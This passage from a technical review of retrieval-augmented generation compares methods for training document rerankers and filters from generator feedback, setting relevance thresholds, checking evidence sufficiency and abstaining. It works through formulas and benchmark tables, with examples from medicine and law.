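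target(document) = exp(p(answer | question, document) / β) / Σ exp(p(answer | question, document) / β)

Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selector's probabilities are from the target:

loss = Σ p(document | question) × log [p(document | question) / target(document)]

With β = 0.2, the targets for A, B and C are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The selector currently gives them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so REPLUG lowers A's weight and raises B's. It also raises C's weight slightly, whereas the summing method lowers it. With enough training, summing would give B all the weight, while REPLUG would give it about 0.79.

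The constant β controls how strongly the target favours the best document. B's target would be 0.96 at β = 0.1, the value in the original experiments, but only 0.43 at β = 1. For long answers, the probability of any exact wording is tiny whichever document the generator reads, so the formula would give every document nearly the same target unless developers use an average per token instead.

Shi and colleagues trained a retriever on 800,000 text passages, using the first 128 tokens of each as the question and the next 128 as the answer. GPT-3 Curie, a 6.7-billion-parameter OpenAI model, scored the top 20 documents for each question. With documents from the trained retriever, eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models predicted new text 7.7% better on average than with no documents. The improvement was 4.7% with the untrained retriever.

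On exam questions in 57 subjects, the extra training made much less difference. OpenAI's Codex scored 68.3% without documents, 71.4% with the retriever before its extra training and 71.8% after it, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding documents.

### Rewarding whole selections

Both methods so far judge documents one at a time, although the generator usually reads several together. Reinforcement learning can score the whole selection. The selector draws documents at random according to its probabilities, the generator answers, and a score for the answer becomes the reward. The update, called a policy gradient, is:

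(reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(selection)

The baseline is the expected reward, so selections that earn more than this become more likely. In the example, suppose the system draws one document, the reward is the chance of a correct answer, and the baseline is 0.298.

| Document drawn | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| B | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.03 |
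| C | +0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |

These changes, averaged over many draws, are proportional to the gradients from summing. But a single draw can be misleading. For example, drawing C raises A's score even though A is no better than C. This noise is the main weakness of policy gradients, while their main strength is that the reward can be any measure of the final answer, including one that depends on the combined effect of several documents.

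In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a reranker on whether the model answers correctly. A word-matching search first finds 100 passages, and the reranker picks from them one at a time. After each pick, the generator, Qwen2.5 7B, answers using the passages chosen so far. The reward depends on whether the response exactly matches the known answer, how much their words overlap, and whether the known answer appears anywhere in the response.

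The researchers' baseline is the reward that the original reranker's choices would have earned at the same step, so the reranker improves only by beating its original version. They had first tried the usual approach in this kind of reinforcement learning, which is to train a separate network to predict the reward, but its predictions were poor because the rewards jumped between a few values.

The table shows the exact-match accuracy of four trained rerankers on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, and AmbigNQ, a set of clarified Google queries. Without a reranker, the system scored 24.2% on HotpotQA and 20.3% on AmbigNQ.

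| Reranker | HotpotQA: original | HotpotQA: trained | AmbigNQ: original | AmbigNQ: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte | 28.2% | 30.0% | 35.5% | 36.6% |
| jina | 28.1% | 29.3% | 32.3% | 32.9% |
| bge | 28.1% | 28.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% |
| qwen3 | 17.0% | 18.4% | 31.2% | 32.5% |

Feedback training added at most 1.8 points. On AmbigNQ, an off-the-shelf reranker had already added at least 10.8 points. Even after training, the qwen3 reranker did worse on HotpotQA than no reranker.

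Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary relevance training on the same questions, because the datasets had no relevance labels for the 100 candidates. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra training on this type of question rather than from the use of answer correctness.

### Combining the two gradients

Gong and colleagues combine a policy gradient with the ordinary kind. Their selector draws a set of k different documents at random, with higher-scoring documents more likely to enter the set. The generator reads each one separately, and the system adds up the weighted predictions. The update follows:

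λ × (loss − baseline) × gradient of log p(set) + gradient of the loss

Training moves the selector against this gradient to lower the loss. The first term, the policy gradient, helps the selector learn which documents to choose. The second, which the researchers call the supervised gradient, adjusts the weights of the documents already in the set. The baseline is the average loss on the other questions in the batch.

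With λ = 1, the formula gives the correct gradient on average, but the estimates are very noisy. A smaller λ reduces the noise but introduces some bias. In the document experiments, the researchers tried only λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001.

For each question, a word-matching search retrieved up to 32 Wikipedia passages, and a reranker chose three of them to pass to one of two small generators. Training changed only the reranker. The table shows results on Google queries with 32 candidate passages.

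| Training of the reranker | Qwen2.5 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B: document recall | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: document recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 74.4% | 31.4% | 74.4% |
| Policy gradient only | 30.8% | 67.5% | 33.2% | 67.3% |
| Sum over the top three | 30.8% | 81.5% | 35.0% | 79.0% |
| REPLUG's matching | 31.1% | 79.2% | 34.5% | 78.1% |
| Supervised gradient only | 32.4% | 82.8% | 35.4% | 81.8% |
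| Both gradients | 33.6% | 84.0% | 36.9% | 82.9% |

The combined method was best in every test. The paper reports that it improved document recall by up to 3.5% over earlier methods, although the Llama results above show a gain of 3.9 points. On TriviaQA with 32 candidates, its accuracy was 66.2% for Qwen and 76.8% for Llama, compared with 63.3% and 75.2% for REPLUG's matching.

Much of the improvement comes from the supervised gradient with randomly drawn sets. This alone beat the earlier methods, and adding the policy gradient gained another 1.2 to 1.5 points on Google queries. Random drawing probably helps because it sometimes includes documents outside the current top three.

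The policy gradient mattered much more in the artificial task with 512 candidates, where the combined method put the best item first 47.6% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the supervised gradient alone. The comparison with REPLUG may favor the new method, because Gong and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the targets much flatter than in the original work.

Accuracy on Google queries rose as the pool of candidate documents grew from 8 to 32, but every method did worse with the larger pool when predicting the next part of a Wikipedia article. A larger pool contains more useful documents but also gives the reranker more chances to choose badly.

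### A reranker that does not read the text

*LURE-RAG* (Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis, 2026) ranks passages with a set of decision trees instead of a neural reranker, which takes time to run on every candidate. The trees receive 14 numbers for each question-passage pair, such as the BM25 score, the passage length, the rarity of its words and the overlap in topics. To create the labels, the researchers had Microsoft's Phi-3 answer each training question with one passage at a time, then scored the answers. Training penalises mistakes near the top of the list more heavily than those lower down.

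They compared this reranker with a small neural model trained with REPLUG's method and with UR-RAG, the same neural model trained with their own ranking loss. The next table shows accuracy on Google queries when each system chose five of ten passages that BM25 found.

| Selection | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-3 3.8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 12.2% | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| BM25's top five | 28.8% | 26.8% | 35.5% |
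| Decision trees (LURE-RAG) | 28.9% | 28.2% | 37.1% |
| Neural, REPLUG's method | 29.3% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Neural, ranking loss (UR-RAG) | 30.0% | 29.3% | 38.2% |

BM25's untrained order already reaches 92–98% of the accuracy of REPLUG's method, so the 97–98% that the paper emphasises for the decision trees is less impressive. The trees still need little compute, and they recover much of the gain over BM25 for two of the three generators.

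The BM25 score was by far the trees' most influential input. None of the 14 inputs represents what a sentence means, so the trees can tell a rule for severe kidney disease from one for healthy kidneys only through word counts and topics. Since the trees still improved the answers, some of what generator feedback teaches must be simple preferences about length and wording, which will not help a system reject a guideline that doesn't apply.

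### Choosing documents that are hard to use

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, train a selector for a different purpose. Their method, BAR-RAG, rewards sets of documents that let the generator answer correctly about half the time. If p is the share of correct answers and c is the target, the main reward is:

reward = min(p / c, (1 − p) / (1 − c))

With c = 0.5, a set of documents that always or never leads to a correct answer earns a reward of 0, one that succeeds half the time earns 1, and one that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.4. An additional, smaller reward for relevance discourages the selector from adding arbitrary noise. To estimate p, the researchers draw eight sets of five documents for each question and have the generator answer ten times with each set. They drop questions that the generator nearly always gets right or wrong, because the choice of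 documents makes little difference for those questions.

In one example, the question asks for a retired Argentine forward who was a main player for the Spanish football club Valencia, and the answer is Claudio López. Over three rounds, the selector kept the two documents about López but moved them down the list and placed other documents around them, such as a profile of Mario Kempes, another Argentine forward who played for Valencia.

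Sun and colleagues then train the generator on these difficult sets and discard the selector, so in use the generator reads an ordinary retriever's top results. For Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy over seven question sets was 26.9% with plain RAG, 28.0% with an added reranker, 31.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved documents, and 39.1% with BAR-RAG.

These gains therefore come from a better generator. On three of the question sets, the full method averaged 44.2%, compared with 36.8% without the generator's training and 42.2% without the selector's training. On HotpotQA, skipping the selector's training raised the score from 38.8% to 41.9%. The selector is unsuitable for choosing documents for real questions, because it learns to avoid sets of documents that make the answer obvious.

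### Using the selector with another generator

Developers replace language models often, so a selector that worked with only one would need frequent retraining. Most of these experiments suggest that the benefits carry over to other models. Shi and colleagues trained with one GPT-3 model and saw gains with seven others. Chandra and colleagues trained decision trees on labels from Phi-3, and the trees helped Qwen2.5 14B slightly more than they helped Phi-3. Wu and colleagues report gains on HotpotQA with several other generators, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

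Feedback from a larger model sometimes trains a better reranker than feedback from the target model. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 3B scored 22.6% with the original reranker, 23.4% with one trained on the 3B model's own feedback, and 23.7% with one trained on feedback from the 7B version. The larger model answers more reliably, so its successes and failures probably depend more on the documents it receives.

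Less encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that each of their four models did best with passages that were useful to it, next best with human-labelled passages, and worst with passages that were useful to another model. Models from the same family shared more useful passages than models from different families.

This result follows partly from the definition of utility. If one model already knows an answer, no passage is useful to it, so its set of useful passages for that question is empty. Another model that does not know the answer then gets no help from that set. A trained selector avoids this problem because it always ranks the candidates by score.

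The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to judge which passages would be useful, and found that each model answered best with passages chosen by a stronger model. Current selectors seem to learn mostly what helps language models in general, so they can be used with different models but miss much of the possible gain for any particular one. Developers who change generators can probably keep the selector, provided they test the new combination.

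### Correct answers as labels in medicine and law

Nearly all of these results come from general questions, such as search-engine queries, trivia and questions written from Wikipedia. The exams that Shi and colleagues used include law, but they report scores only for broad groups of subjects. None of the experiments involved selecting clinical guidelines, court decisions or company filings.

Answer-based labels are useful in these fields because a generator that reads an outdated dose will usually answer wrongly, so the old edition gets a low score however closely it resembles the new one. As with contrastive training, the selector can apply this distinction to new questions only if the text contains some sign of which edition is current.

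Correct answers are still a weak label for evidence, because a generator may not need the document to answer correctly. In the guideline tests of Bergamaschi and colleagues, the strongest model wrote plans that followed the guidelines for most scenarios without any documents. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the correct guideline would have no utility in those scenarios, although a doctor would still want it to check the plan. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this kind of value, including whether an answer can be traced to a source.

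A generator can also answer correctly by luck. Suppose it guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, and adding an irrelevant passage makes it guess again. The chance that it is wrong without the passage and right with it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so about five of every 20 irrelevant passages would appear useful. Generating repeated answers, like the ten per set in BAR-RAG, reduces this error but multiplies the computation.

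Repetition does not help when the wrong document reliably leads to the right answer. If a new edition of a guideline keeps an old recommendation, the selector gets full credit for choosing either edition and learns to accept the old one. It may then choose the old edition on a question where the two differ. Financial filings that repeat the previous year's figures create the same problem.

In Gong and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, training the reranker by policy gradient alone raised answer accuracy on Google queries from 26.5% to 30.8% but lowered document recall from 74.4% to 67.5%. Llama showed the same pattern. This trade may be acceptable for trivia, but a lawyer who has to cite the source would be worse off. The other training methods in the comparison raised both measures, so the conflict is avoidable.

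The opposite error occurs when the generator fails to use a good document. The weakest model in Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests sometimes did not follow the correct guideline even when the full text was in its prompt. A selector trained on that model's answers could learn to avoid the correct guideline in such cases. Using a stronger model or shorter passages would produce better labels.

The known answers can also be out of date. The answer to a training question written before the 2025 change in American blood pressure guidance might be lifestyle changes for a patient who should now receive medication. Training would then reward the selector for choosing the old guideline and penalise it for choosing the new one. Developers need to revise the answers as well as the documents whenever the guidance changes.

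Removing documents tests more directly whether an answer depends on them. Sun and colleagues removed the documents their trained generator had cited and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on Google queries fell from 46.9% to 20.4%, whereas it was 47.3% with only the cited documents. The cited evidence therefore mattered in most cases, although the model could still answer about a fifth of the questions from the remaining documents or its own knowledge.

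Developers could build this test into the label by crediting a document only when removing it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. But this would still reward an old guideline that happened to supply the right answer, and if two documents both contained that answer, neither would get credit. Training for applicability requires information from outside the generator. BAR-RAG already gives zero reward to any selection in the wrong format. A medical or legal system could do the same for any selection that includes a document excluded by the rules on date, place or authority, even if the final answer is correct.

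## Filters that discard retrieved documents

A filter compares each passage with a fixed standard instead of with the other passages, so it can keep nine passages for one question and none for the next. Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024) argue in *DIRAS* that passages should be scored individually because some questions have much more relevant material than others.

Suppose a search returns 16 passages, of which 4 are relevant, and a filter keeps 90% of the relevant ones and discards 80% of the irrelevant ones. On average it keeps 3.6 relevant and 2.4 irrelevant passages, so precision rises from 25% to 60%.

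This filter can still fail in two ways. If the answer needs all four relevant passages and the filter's errors are independent, it keeps all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). And if none of the 16 passages is relevant, about three still get through, and the filter discards all 16 only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). To return an empty list even half the time, it would have to discard nearly 96% of irrelevant passages. Real errors are probably not independent, because similar passages tend to pass or fail together, so the filter should keep all four relevant passages, or discard all 16 irrelevant ones, somewhat more often than these figures suggest.

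### Classifiers trained on relevance labels

The simplest filter is a classifier that takes a question and one passage and outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. Ni and colleagues built one for company climate reports. Its input also includes a written definition of what counts as relevant to the question. They had GPT-4 label pairs of questions and passages, with half the passages from the retriever's top five and half from outside it, then fine-tuned smaller open models to reproduce those labels.

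Human annotators labelled the test data, which used new questions and reports. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 82.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances precision and recall, while GPT-4 scored 86.3. At ranking passages, the Llama model did about as well as GPT-4 (89.2 versus 88.5) and much better than OpenAI's large embedding model (69.4).

The written definition made a small difference, since GPT-4's F1 was 84.1 without it. It may matter more in medicine and law, where it could state conditions that a topic match misses, such as the patient's kidney function or the court's jurisdiction. *ICA-RAG* (2025), a system for diagnosing diseases, makes a similar check without training. It prompts a language model to look for conflicts between the patient's details and each document, and keeps only the documents the model marks as supported. Kim and colleagues, in their expert evaluation of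 medical RAG, trained a filter on 3,200 question-passage pairs labelled by experts.

### Testing whether a passage supports an answer

A passage about the right drug may count as relevant even if it doesn't give the dose. An entailment test is stricter because it checks whether a proposed answer follows from the passage. The test uses a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled for whether one follows from the other.

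The system does not yet have the answer, so it has to draft one first, and a wrong draft can make the test reject the right passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such a test works when it is given the correct answer. On 115 difficult examples, 93.8% of the texts that an 11-billion-parameter entailment model accepted contained enough information, but the model accepted only 72.6% of the texts that contained enough. Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared a filter of this kind with fine-tuning the generator.

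*SURE-RAG* (2026) uses three labels instead of two to separate evidence that contradicts an answer from evidence that fails to support it. In medicine, a contradiction is worth investigating because the search may have returned two editions of the same guideline, though the test cannot determine which edition is in force.

### A filter trained on the generator's confidence

The utility labels described earlier don't count a passage as useful if the generator answers correctly both with and without it. *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Sohn, Park and colleagues, 2024) gets more information from these cases by also measuring how the passage changes the generator's confidence.

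The generator answers each training question with and without the passage, and writes a step-by-step explanation, or rationale. The researchers check the answers and calculate the perplexity of the rationale, which is high when the model gives its words low probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(token))

Here L is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a passage raises those probabilities to 0.8, the perplexity falls to 1.25, a reduction of 0.75. The reduction counts as a real improvement in confidence only if it is among the largest 25%. The labels also depend on whether the answer is correct, because a model can be confident and wrong.

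Sohn and colleagues used these labels to train Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, to classify one passage at a time as helpful or not for a given question. In one test question, a man with chronic lung disease is still short of breath after drug treatment. Without documents, the generator's answer was to put a breathing tube into his windpipe. With retrieved passages, one of which described a collapsed lung under pressure, its answer was to insert a needle into his chest. After the filter removed that passage, the generator gave the correct answer, breathing support through a mask.

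The table shows the effect of filtering alone on two sets of medical exam questions, using Llama 3 8B and at most one passage.

| Evidence | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 57.7% | 53.5% |
| Top passage, unfiltered | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Top passage, GPT-4o as filter | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| Top passage, rationale-guided filter | 58.6% | 55.8% |

The small filter matched GPT-4o and gained 3.3 and 4.5 points over using the unfiltered passage. The gains over using no documents were only 0.9 and 2.3 points, so much of the improvement came from undoing the harm that retrieval had caused. Sohn and colleagues credit their perplexity labels for the lead over Adaptive-RAG, which learns only from whether answers are correct. But Adaptive-RAG also reads only the question, not the passage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

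The full system also searches with the model's rationale instead of the question, and takes equal numbers of passages from research abstracts, full papers, textbooks and guidelines. It raised average accuracy over three exams from 60.2% to 66.3% for Llama 3 8B, and from 86.0% to 86.9% for GPT-4o. The filter contributed a modest part of the improvement. On MedQA, Llama's largest gain over using no documents was 5.7 points without the filter and 6.9 with it. Each training label covers a single passage, so two passages that help only in combination may both be labeled unhelpful.

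### A reranker that writes comments

*Verbal-R3* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reranker that reads a search query and one passage, comments on how the passage relates to the query, and then gives a score from 1 to 5. The researchers trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to imitate examples written by gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. They then used reinforcement learning to train a generator that searches repeatedly and reads the comments instead of the passages.

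Paraphrasing the passages did not help. An existing search agent, Search-R1, averaged 38.8% over seven sets of general questions when it read the original passages, 37.8% with paraphrases and 41.9% with comments from the large model. The full system, with a 3-billion-parameter generator and reranker, reached 45.4%. A version trained with the same reranking but with full passages scored 42.7%, so the comments accounted for less than half of the 6.6-point gain over Search-R1.

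As tested, Verbal-R3 always passes on the three best comments out of 15, so it filters text within passages but does not vary the number of passages. A minimum score would let the number vary and would be easy to add. In medicine, the comments would let a doctor see why the system used a document. But if a comment leaves out a contraindication, the generator never receives it, even though the system found the right passage. Passing on the original text with the comment would reduce this risk but lengthen the prompt. Park and colleagues warn that errors in the comments can accumulate over repeated searches.

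### Gates inside the model

Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, keep the retrieved text out of the prompt altogether. A separate encoder turns each token of the passages into a vector. A small network, the gate, then compares that vector with the generator's internal state and outputs a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(w · [token vector, generator state] + a)

The function σ squeezes any number into that range, and training sets w and a. ReFilter multiplies each weight by a learned factor for the token's position, adds up the weighted vectors, normalises the sum, and adds the result to the generator's internal state. Training changes the encoder and the gate but not the generator. It minimises:

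loss = −log p(correct answer) + λ × average weight

The second term encourages low weights, so that a token gets a high weight only if it helps to predict the answer.

Chen and colleagues trained ReFilter on 150,000 general examples and tested it on five sets of biomedical questions, using documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy.

| Generator | No documents | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter |
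|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.9% | 30.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.8% | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.0% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

The gains over ordinary RAG are consistent but small, at 1.0 to 2.8 points. On four sets of general questions, weighting whole passages instead of single tokens lowered the average from 25.2 to 24.1, and removing the gate lowered it to 24.4. But on HotpotQA, both simpler versions did better than the full one. ReFilter also lost less accuracy than its rivals when the researchers replaced a third or two-thirds of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical text. Because the questions were general, this text was easy to tell apart from useful evidence, so the test does not show how the gate handles irrelevant text that resembles useful evidence.

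A further limitation of ReFilter in high-stakes use, which follows from its formulas, is that its gate cannot reject a whole set of passages by giving them all low weights. ReFilter normalises the sum, so dividing every weight by ten leaves the result almost unchanged, and the gate can only favour some tokens over others. ReFilter also needs access to the generator's internal state, which commercial services rarely provide.

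### Setting the threshold

A filter that outputs a probability needs a threshold, and the right one depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a passage is relevant, M the cost of missing a relevant passage, and D the cost of letting in a distractor. Discarding the passage has an expected cost of p × M, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Keeping it is cheaper when:

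p > D / (D + M)

For a trivia question, missing a relevant passage might do twice as much harm as including a distractor, which gives a relevance threshold of 0.33. If the passage might contain a contraindication, missing it could do 50 times as much harm as a distractor would, and the threshold falls to 0.02. The filter would then keep a passage with a 10% chance of being relevant when answering the medical question but discard it when answering the trivia question.

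The effect also shows up in the example with 16 passages. Suppose a looser filter keeps 99% of relevant passages but discards only half of the irrelevant ones. Setting the cost of a distractor at 1 gives these averages:

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages missed | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Distractors kept | 2.4 | 6 |
| Chance that all four relevant passages survive | 66% | 96% |
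| Total cost if a miss costs 2 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 | 22.4 | 8.0 |

The loose filter becomes the better choice once a miss does more than ten times as much harm as a distractor. In practice D varies by passage. The experiments on distractors showed that one passage may be harmless while another may lower the generator's accuracy by ten points.

Evidence on medical errors supports treating omissions as serious. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a benchmark that counts harm from what medical advice leaves out as well as from what it recommends. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that the benchmark tested 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools, and that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. These were omissions from the advice, and a model can leave out a step even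 when the relevant document is in its prompt. A strict filter could also cause omissions by discarding that document.

Low thresholds can work well outside medicine too. *ReAG* (2025) answers questions about images and did best with a threshold of 0.1, which removes only the passages that its filter scores as very unlikely to be relevant.

The rules on date, place and authority can exclude documents known to be inapplicable, even when the filter is loose.

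### Choosing a threshold from examples

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten passages scored at 0.1 is relevant. Raw similarity scores do not have this property. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping every passage with a cosine similarity above 0.50 retained 76% of the relevant text on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions. Raising the cut-off to 0.60 reduced the average to 43%.

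They instead set the cut-off with conformal prediction, which needs only a set of passages already labelled as relevant. To keep 90% of relevant passages with 99 labelled examples, the system ranks the examples from highest to lowest score and uses the 90th score as its cut-off. In general, with n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, it uses the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

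On a collection of news documents, a target of 95% removed 22% of the text and raised a measure of the answer's factual quality from 0.69 to 0.72. A target of 80% removed 53% and left quality at 0.68, about the same as with no filter.

The guarantee applies to individual passages, not to whole answers. With a target of 95% and independent errors, all four passages in the earlier example would be kept 81% of the time. Keeping all four 95% of the time would require a target of 98.7%. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones, which may not hold when a hospital adds a specialty or a guideline changes. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related method that filters the claims in an answer, and found it fragile when the data changed or distractors were present.

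### Checking whether the kept passages are enough

The passages a filter keeps may all be relevant and still not contain the answer. For the question "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?", a passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director is relevant, but the question can't be answered without another passage giving his birth year.

Joren and colleagues define a set of passages as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. The check therefore requires only the question and the whole set of passages, not the correct answer, and outputs yes or no. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one example but no special training, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

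A plausible answer may be wrong, so an outdated guideline that gives a clear dose counts as sufficient. A single overall judgement can also overlook a missing fact. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) therefore lists the facts a question requires and checks each one, which helps only if the list is complete. For the invented patient with atrial fibrillation, the list might include the dose, the kidney function it applies to and the reasons not to give the drug.

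Telling the generator to abstain when the retrieved documents lack the answer is unreliable. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), an instruction to abstain worked well for small models when the evidence was missing, but not when a passage stated a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one.

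Chen, Hua and Xiao therefore built RINSE, a separate check that runs before the generator. It adds up three scores: how well the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state looks more like its state with sufficient or insufficient evidence. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. This comparison favours RINSE because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which produced many ties, and each tie counted as half a correct answer.

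GPT-6 Luna did better, by 79.9% to 68.4%, on the test in which people had written unanswerable questions to fit a passage, which is the test most like a search that returns many look-alike documents. When RINSE decided whether to call the 12 generators, they answered 51.1% of unsupported questions, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of supported questions, down from 86.1%. This is an improvement, but the generators still answered about half of the unsupported questions, which is far too many for a clinic.

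### When nothing survives

If the filter keeps nothing or too little evidence, the system can search again, answer from parametric knowledge, or decline. Searching again is usually the best first step because a filter cannot add documents that the search missed. Kim and colleagues, who developed the search that steers away from a rival diagnosis, examined 587 cases in which it led to a correct answer and a search using ordinary hypothetical answers did not. In 85.2% of them, the two searches had no documents in common among their top five, so no filter on the weaker search's top five could have recovered the evidence that the other search found.

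The new search should therefore use different terms or a different collection. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a trained model checks the evidence after each search and triggers another if something is missing. The model accepted 6.4% of insufficient evidence sets and rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. This balance is sensible when wrongly rejecting a set only leads to another search, though the system needs a limit on the number of searches.

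If further searches fail, the model may still answer correctly. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, so always declining would lose many correct answers. But the system has to tell the user that no document supports the answer, and it has to drop any instruction to answer only from the passages.

The filter should also remove the leftover passages. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is appropriate because the documents answered some of the questions. However, the models were also more likely to give wrong answers when they had documents that did not answer the question.

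Joren and colleagues trained a simple model to predict errors from the sufficiency verdict and the generator's estimate that its answer is correct. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk is too high, and its operators can set a stricter limit for medicine than for creative writing. Adding the sufficiency verdict raised accuracy on answered questions by more than 10 points in the best case, compared with using the generator's confidence alone. The verdict made no difference in another case, where the generator was right only 18.4% of the time overall.

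On a drug dose or a point of law, declining to answer is usually safer than answering without a source, but the system can decline only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents only partly cover, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. If a doctor asks which anticoagulant to use and at what dose, the system could name the drug, cite the source, and state clearly that it found no applicable guidance on the dose.

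## Training the answering model to ignore irrelevant documents

Every selector lets some irrelevant documents through, so developers can also train the generator to ignore them. They fine-tune it on some prompts that contain a relevant passage and others that contain an irrelevant one, so that it learns which passages to use. In medicine and law, a generator trained this way may also ignore a new guideline that contradicts its parametric knowledge.

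### How a training example is built

An early version of the method comes from Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They started with questions whose answers they knew and added one passage to each. With equal probability, it was the top search result, a low-ranked result, or a random passage, meaning the top result for a different question. The correct answer stayed the same, and training minimised the ordinary loss:

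loss = −Σ log p(next token of the answer | passage, question, earlier tokens)

The model can lower this loss by reading the answer from the passage when the passage contains it, but only by recalling the answer when the passage is about something else. The examples therefore teach the model when to rely on the passage, even though the passages aren't labeled as relevant or irrelevant.

For questions that need several steps, a GPT-3 model wrote the intermediate questions and answers, and each step got its own passage. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on at most 1,000 questions per question set. Training took no more than 3.5 hours on one graphics processor.

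They compared this training with an entailment filter, which needs no change to the generator. The system answers once with the passage and once without, and uses the answer given with the passage only if the passage supports it. The table shows scores on Google queries and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. In the "None" row, the scores for the trained model come from a version trained and tested without passages.

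| Passage supplied | Google: untrained | Google: with filter | Google: trained | 2Wiki: untrained | 2Wiki: with filter | 2Wiki: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | – | 34.1 | 32.0 | – | 42.2 |
| Top result | 40.6 | 37.0 | 45.7 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 66.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 31.0 | 29.8 | 37.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 45.0 |
| Random | 22.0 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 41.6 |

The filter removed nearly all the harm from random passages, but it also discarded useful ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it cut the benefit of the top result from 21 points to 7. The researchers examined cases where a helpful passage had a low entailment score and found that the passage did support the answer in about half of them. In at least a third of the rest, the model's output was correct but did not follow directly from the passage. The researchers suggest that this is partly because models can combine a passage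 with their own knowledge.

The trained model did almost as well with random passages as the version that never saw any, so it had learned to ignore them. It still gained from low-ranked results. Compared with training only on top results, training on the mixture lowered the score on Google queries with the top result by only 0.6 points, from 46.3 to 45.7, and raised the score with random passages by 2.4 points, from 31.4 to 33.8.

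Random passages are much easier to ignore than an old edition of the right guideline. Later work trained models on harder examples, with mixed results. Training on the most distracting passages helped in experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, but in *Lost in the Noise* this kind of fine-tuning mostly made a reasoning model worse, while reinforcement learning improved it.

### When the model should say it does not know

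Yoran and colleagues train the model to give the correct answer even when the passage is irrelevant. If the model doesn't know the answer, such an example trains it to guess. They reduced this problem by dropping Google queries that GPT-3 got wrong, but a smaller model may not know everything GPT-3 does. For a clinical or legal system, "I don't know" is often a better response than a guess.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, trained models to give that response with reinforcement learning. Each question came with two texts, one containing the answer and one that was nearly the same but lacked a key fact. The rewards were:

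| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains the answer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Text lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An answer from memory loses a point if the text does not support it, even if the answer is correct. This rule is strict but reasonable for a system that must cite its sources.

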